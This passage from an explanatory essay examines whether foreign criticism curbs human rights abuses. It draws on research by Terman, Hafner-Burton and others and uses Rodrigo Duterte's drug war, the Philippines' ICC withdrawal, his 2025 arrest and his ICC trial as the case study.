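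A leader can also benefit from foreign criticism by presenting it as an attack on the nation. When President Barack Obama planned to raise the killings with Duterte in September 2016, Duterte publicly insulted him and brought up massacres by American troops during the US occupation of the Philippines. Filipinos could think the historical complaint was fair whatever they thought of the drug war. An argument about whether Americans have the right to lecture Filipinos also draws attention away from the killings in Manila and who committed them.

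*The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), by the political scientist Rochelle Terman, argues that the effect of criticism depends largely on the relationship between the two governments, and that shaming is most common where it is least effective. A friendly government has something to withhold, such as aid or military help, and the target's public is less likely to assume bad faith. But criticising a friend puts the friendship at risk, so governments seldom do it. They criticise rivals freely, although a rival's criticism is the easiest to dismiss and can make defiance popular.

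Some of the evidence comes from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review each other's human rights records. Terman and Erik Voeten found in *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018) that governments went easier on their strategic partners, but governments under review were more likely to accept a partner's recommendations. A government can accept a recommendation and then ignore it, so this is better evidence of how governments respond diplomatically than of whether they curb abuses.

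The United States was the Philippines' oldest ally, yet American criticism in 2016 led Duterte to announce that he was turning towards China. After a US senator objected to a sale of about 26,000 rifles to the Philippine police, Duterte said he could buy weapons elsewhere, and China later donated some. An ally loses much of its leverage when another country can supply the same goods. American pressure also ended quickly. In April 2017 Trump, by then president, telephoned Duterte and praised his "unbelievable job on the drug problem".

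### What happens to states that critics name

One leader's record cannot show whether shaming usually works. *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton's study of 145 countries between 1975 and 2000, compared criticism by the UN's human rights commission, Amnesty International and the Western news media with what governments did afterwards. Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, but killings, torture and other political terror usually continued and sometimes increased.

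Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A government may be able to change an election law but not control its police. It may also replace one abuse with another, as when a ruler allows an election to satisfy critics and then has opponents beaten to avoid losing it. In that case, a critic who looked only at the election law would record a success.

Later researchers found improvement under narrower conditions, though they disagree about which conditions matter.

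| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amanda Murdie and David Davis (2012), *Shaming and Blaming* | Criticism by more than 400 human rights organisations | Conduct improved where these groups also worked inside the country, or where other governments and bodies added pressure |
| Matthew Krain (2012), *J'accuse!* | Genocides and mass political killings already under way, 1976–2008 | Criticism was followed by less severe killing |
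| Cullen Hendrix and Wendy Wong (2013), *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* | Criticism of different kinds of government | Autocracies improved; democracies and partial democracies did not, and some got worse |

Hendrix and Wong argue that people in a country with a fairly free press learn little from foreign criticism because they already know about the abuses. That describes the Philippines, where local reporters photographed bodies in the street almost every night. Murdie and Davis's result suggests that criticism was more likely to work there, since the Philippines also had active human rights groups and plenty of outside pressure. Both results can be true as averages over many countries, but no one could have used either to predict Duterte's response with much confidence.

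All these studies face a selection problem, because critics mostly name the worst abusers. Suppose critics name only governments that kill 1,000 people a year, not those that kill 100, and being named makes a government cut its killings by 20%. The named governments still kill 800 people a year each, eight times as many as the others. A simple comparison would suggest that shaming does harm, even though it saved 200 lives a year in each named country.

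Comparing each government with its own past helps, but killings often rise to a peak that attracts criticism and then fall for other reasons, which makes shaming look more effective than it is. If critics speak up at the start of a crisis, shaming can look less effective than it is. There is no sharp cutoff like OSHA's for which governments get criticised, so researchers cannot compare near-identical cases on either side of it. Monitors have also become stricter over time, as Christopher Fariss argued in 2014, so a government that improves can keep the same poor score.

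### Leaving the court

The Philippines joined the ICC in 2011. The court tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity when their own countries fail to do so. Its prosecutor began a preliminary examination of the drug war in February 2018. Five weeks later Duterte announced that the Philippines would leave, and the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019. He had laughed off the UN, which could only criticise him, but he took a formal step to escape a court that could imprison him.

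Withdrawing the Philippines from the court did not shield Duterte. Under the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, withdrawal takes effect only after a year and does not stop the court from continuing with a matter it was already considering. Without that rule, any leader under suspicion could escape the court by withdrawing their country from it.

Duterte's lawyers argued that the court could not act after the withdrawal, and their point about timing was reasonable, since judges did not authorise a full investigation until September 2021. The court rejected their challenge in October 2025, according to JURIST's *ICC confirms jurisdiction in Philippines ex-president Duterte case* (2026). Its appeals judges agreed on 22 April 2026, with one dissenting in part. According to Human Rights Watch's *ICC court sends Duterte case to trial* (2026), the case can cover crimes only up to 16 March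 2019, the day before the withdrawal took effect, so the court cannot try him for killings in the last three years of his presidency.

### The break with the Marcos family

The ICC has no police force and depends on governments to make arrests. It has issued warrants for Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu (Corder, 2026, *Duterte defense tells International Criminal Court drug war killings aren't crimes against humanity*). But both men lead countries that are not members, and both remain free. Duterte seemed similarly safe when he left office. His daughter Sara had just become vice-president as the running mate of the new president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. In January 2024 Marcos said his government would "not lift a finger" to help the court's investigation.

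The two families were already falling out. That month Duterte publicly called Marcos a drug addict, which Marcos denied. Sara Duterte left the cabinet in June. In November she said she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos, his wife and the speaker of the House of Representatives if she was killed. She later said this was not a real threat. The House impeached her on 5 February 2025.

ICC judges issued a secret warrant for Rodrigo Duterte on 7 March 2025. Philippine police arrested him at Manila airport four days later, when he returned from Hong Kong, and put him on a plane to The Hague that night. President Marcos said that his government was meeting its obligations to Interpol, which had passed on the warrant. His officials had said the previous November that they would feel bound to honour a request from Interpol.

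Duterte's supporters call the case politically motivated. The rift probably explains why the police carried out the warrant, because Marcos could have refused, and a president allied with the Dutertes almost certainly would have. But it does not explain why the warrant existed, since the prosecutor began examining the killings four years before Marcos took office and the judges approved the investigation while Duterte was still president. Marcos has also shown little sign of a moral conversion. Human Rights Watch notes that he has never repudiated the war on drugs as a policy or cancelled Duterte's orders.

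In the compliance inequality, the possible penalty, L, was enormous from the start, but q, the chance that someone would impose it, was close to zero while Duterte or his allies controlled the police. That chance rose mainly because of a quarrel between politicians. The court's work still mattered, because without years of collecting evidence it would have had no warrant ready when Marcos became willing to act on one.

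### His own words as evidence

The three charges concern a small sample of the killings. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), which sent the case to trial on 23 April, lists 78 victims.

| Charge | Period | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Killings in and around Davao while he was mayor | 2013 to June 2016 | 19 murders |
| Killings of "high-value targets" while he was president | July 2016 to July 2017 | 14 murders |
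| Neighbourhood clearance operations while he was president | July 2016 to September 2018 | 43 murders and 2 attempted murders |

By the time the trial opened, the list had grown to 84 murders and two attempted murders, according to ABC News. Prosecutors say that Duterte and his officials shared a plan to kill suspected criminals and used police and hired gunmen to carry it out. They therefore have to connect his decisions to shootings by people he may never have met, and his public statements help them do so.

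| What prosecutors want to show | Duterte's own statements | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| He ran a death squad in Davao | He told senators in October 2024 that he had one | Insiders describe how he recruited and equipped it |
| He paid for it with public money | He admitted this in public | A city document lists a squad member as a city worker |
| He planned to extend the killings nationwide | Before his election, he said he would tell police and soldiers to kill criminals | A police plan and interviews with his officials |
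| He encouraged the killers | He promised rewards, pardons and promotions | Insiders describe payments, and one says the speeches encouraged him to kill |

He also read out the names of alleged drug offenders and threatened them with death, and gunmen or police later killed some of them.

The speeches cannot prove who killed a particular person, so the judges also relied on witnesses, police reports and video. Many of the most important witnesses took part in the killings. Nicholas Kaufman, then Duterte's lead lawyer, called them "vicious self-confessed murderers" and said nobody had tested their credibility, according to VERA Files' *ICC judges commit Duterte to full trial*. A court would have good reason to doubt such witnesses if nothing else supported them, but a former gunman's account of a death squad is harder to dismiss when Duterte, who is accused of running it, has told the Senate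 that it existed.

One of Duterte's few concessions became evidence against him. In January 2017, after the public learned that police officers had murdered a South Korean businessman, he took the police off the campaign for several weeks. The judges wrote that he did this to appease criticism, and cited data showing the "first sustained drop in rate of killings per night" of his presidency. The criticism apparently saved lives for a time. The drop also suggests that he could reduce the killings when he chose to, which prosecutors must show to establish that he controlled them.

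Hebblethwaite's admission to MPs exposed P&O only to paying compensation it had already offered. Duterte's admissions concerned murder, which has no time limit for prosecution at the ICC. They earned him votes and applause straight away, while any punishment was years off and depended on his losing power. He was 71 when he became president, so he might reasonably have expected never to face it.

### The defence

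Duterte pleaded not guilty when the trial opened on 30 November 2026. His lawyers accept that he made the speeches but deny that they were orders. His new lead lawyer, Peter Haynes, told the judges that prosecutors had chosen the most shocking clips and left out passages in which Duterte told police to shoot only if their lives were in danger. According to *Hyperbolic frequency* (Lozada, 2026), a column sympathetic to Duterte, Haynes also argued that foreign lawyers and judges could miss the cultural context. He said Filipinos understood the threats as a tough-guy act meant to frighten criminals into reforming.

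In the April decision, the judges acknowledged the passages about self-defence but found that some of the same speeches contained explicit instructions to kill unlawfully, and that Duterte sometimes said people should die whether or not they posed a threat. They also rejected the defence's claim that "neutralise", a word in the police plan, meant only to arrest or restrain. Insiders said it meant to kill, and officials marked people on a target list as neutralised on the day they died.

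Haynes also pointed out that voters had heard Duterte's language and elected him anyway. This explains well why foreign criticism did him so little harm, but it is a weak defence to murder, because a majority cannot consent to the killing of somebody else. Voters also never judged his conduct as president at a presidential election, because the constitution limits presidents to one term.

Haynes's legal argument is more substantial. He told the judges that no court in The Hague had ever won a conviction for crimes against humanity committed outside an armed conflict. The Rome Statute requires only a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population", not a conflict, but the ICC has struggled with such cases. Its prosecutions over election violence in Kenya collapsed, and it acquitted Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Ivory Coast. Those cases failed for lack of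 evidence, not because there was no armed conflict. They suggest that the charges against Duterte may be hard to prove, but they give little support for dismissing them.

The defence also says there was no state policy to kill, and that witnesses may have received cash, jobs, immunity or pardons for testifying. Philippine officials do have a political interest in a conviction, but Duterte's lawyers will be able to question each witness about any such offer. CNA's *Duterte's lawyer tells ICC his case should be tossed out* (2026) reports Haynes's complaint that the court has "supplanted" Philippine justice. That complaint would be stronger if Philippine courts had convicted more than a handful of police officers for the killings.

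### The trial so far

The judges who confirmed the charges needed only "substantial grounds to believe" them. To convict Duterte, the trial judges must be sure of his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and they will have to decide which insiders to believe. Deputy prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan opened by calling Duterte "clear and unapologetic" about his aim (Gavilan, 2026, *ICC deputy prosecutor*). The first witness was Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who had interviewed Duterte and whose news site had covered the killings.

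Prosecutors repeatedly played Duterte's speeches in the first week. AFP's *From Maria Ressa's emotional testimony to Duterte's own words* quotes one in which he recalled warning criminals to leave his city: "If not, I will really kill you. So I killed them." He smirked during another, an obscene speech he had given in Hong Kong shortly before his arrest.

Duterte is 81, and his lawyers say his memory is severely impaired. A panel of medical experts unanimously found that he could understand the charges and instruct his lawyers, according to the International Criminal Court's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). The judges have cut court sessions to an hour each to avoid exhausting him, and prosecutors may call up to 100 witnesses. A verdict is unlikely before 2028, according to AsiaOne, and the case will end without one if he dies first.
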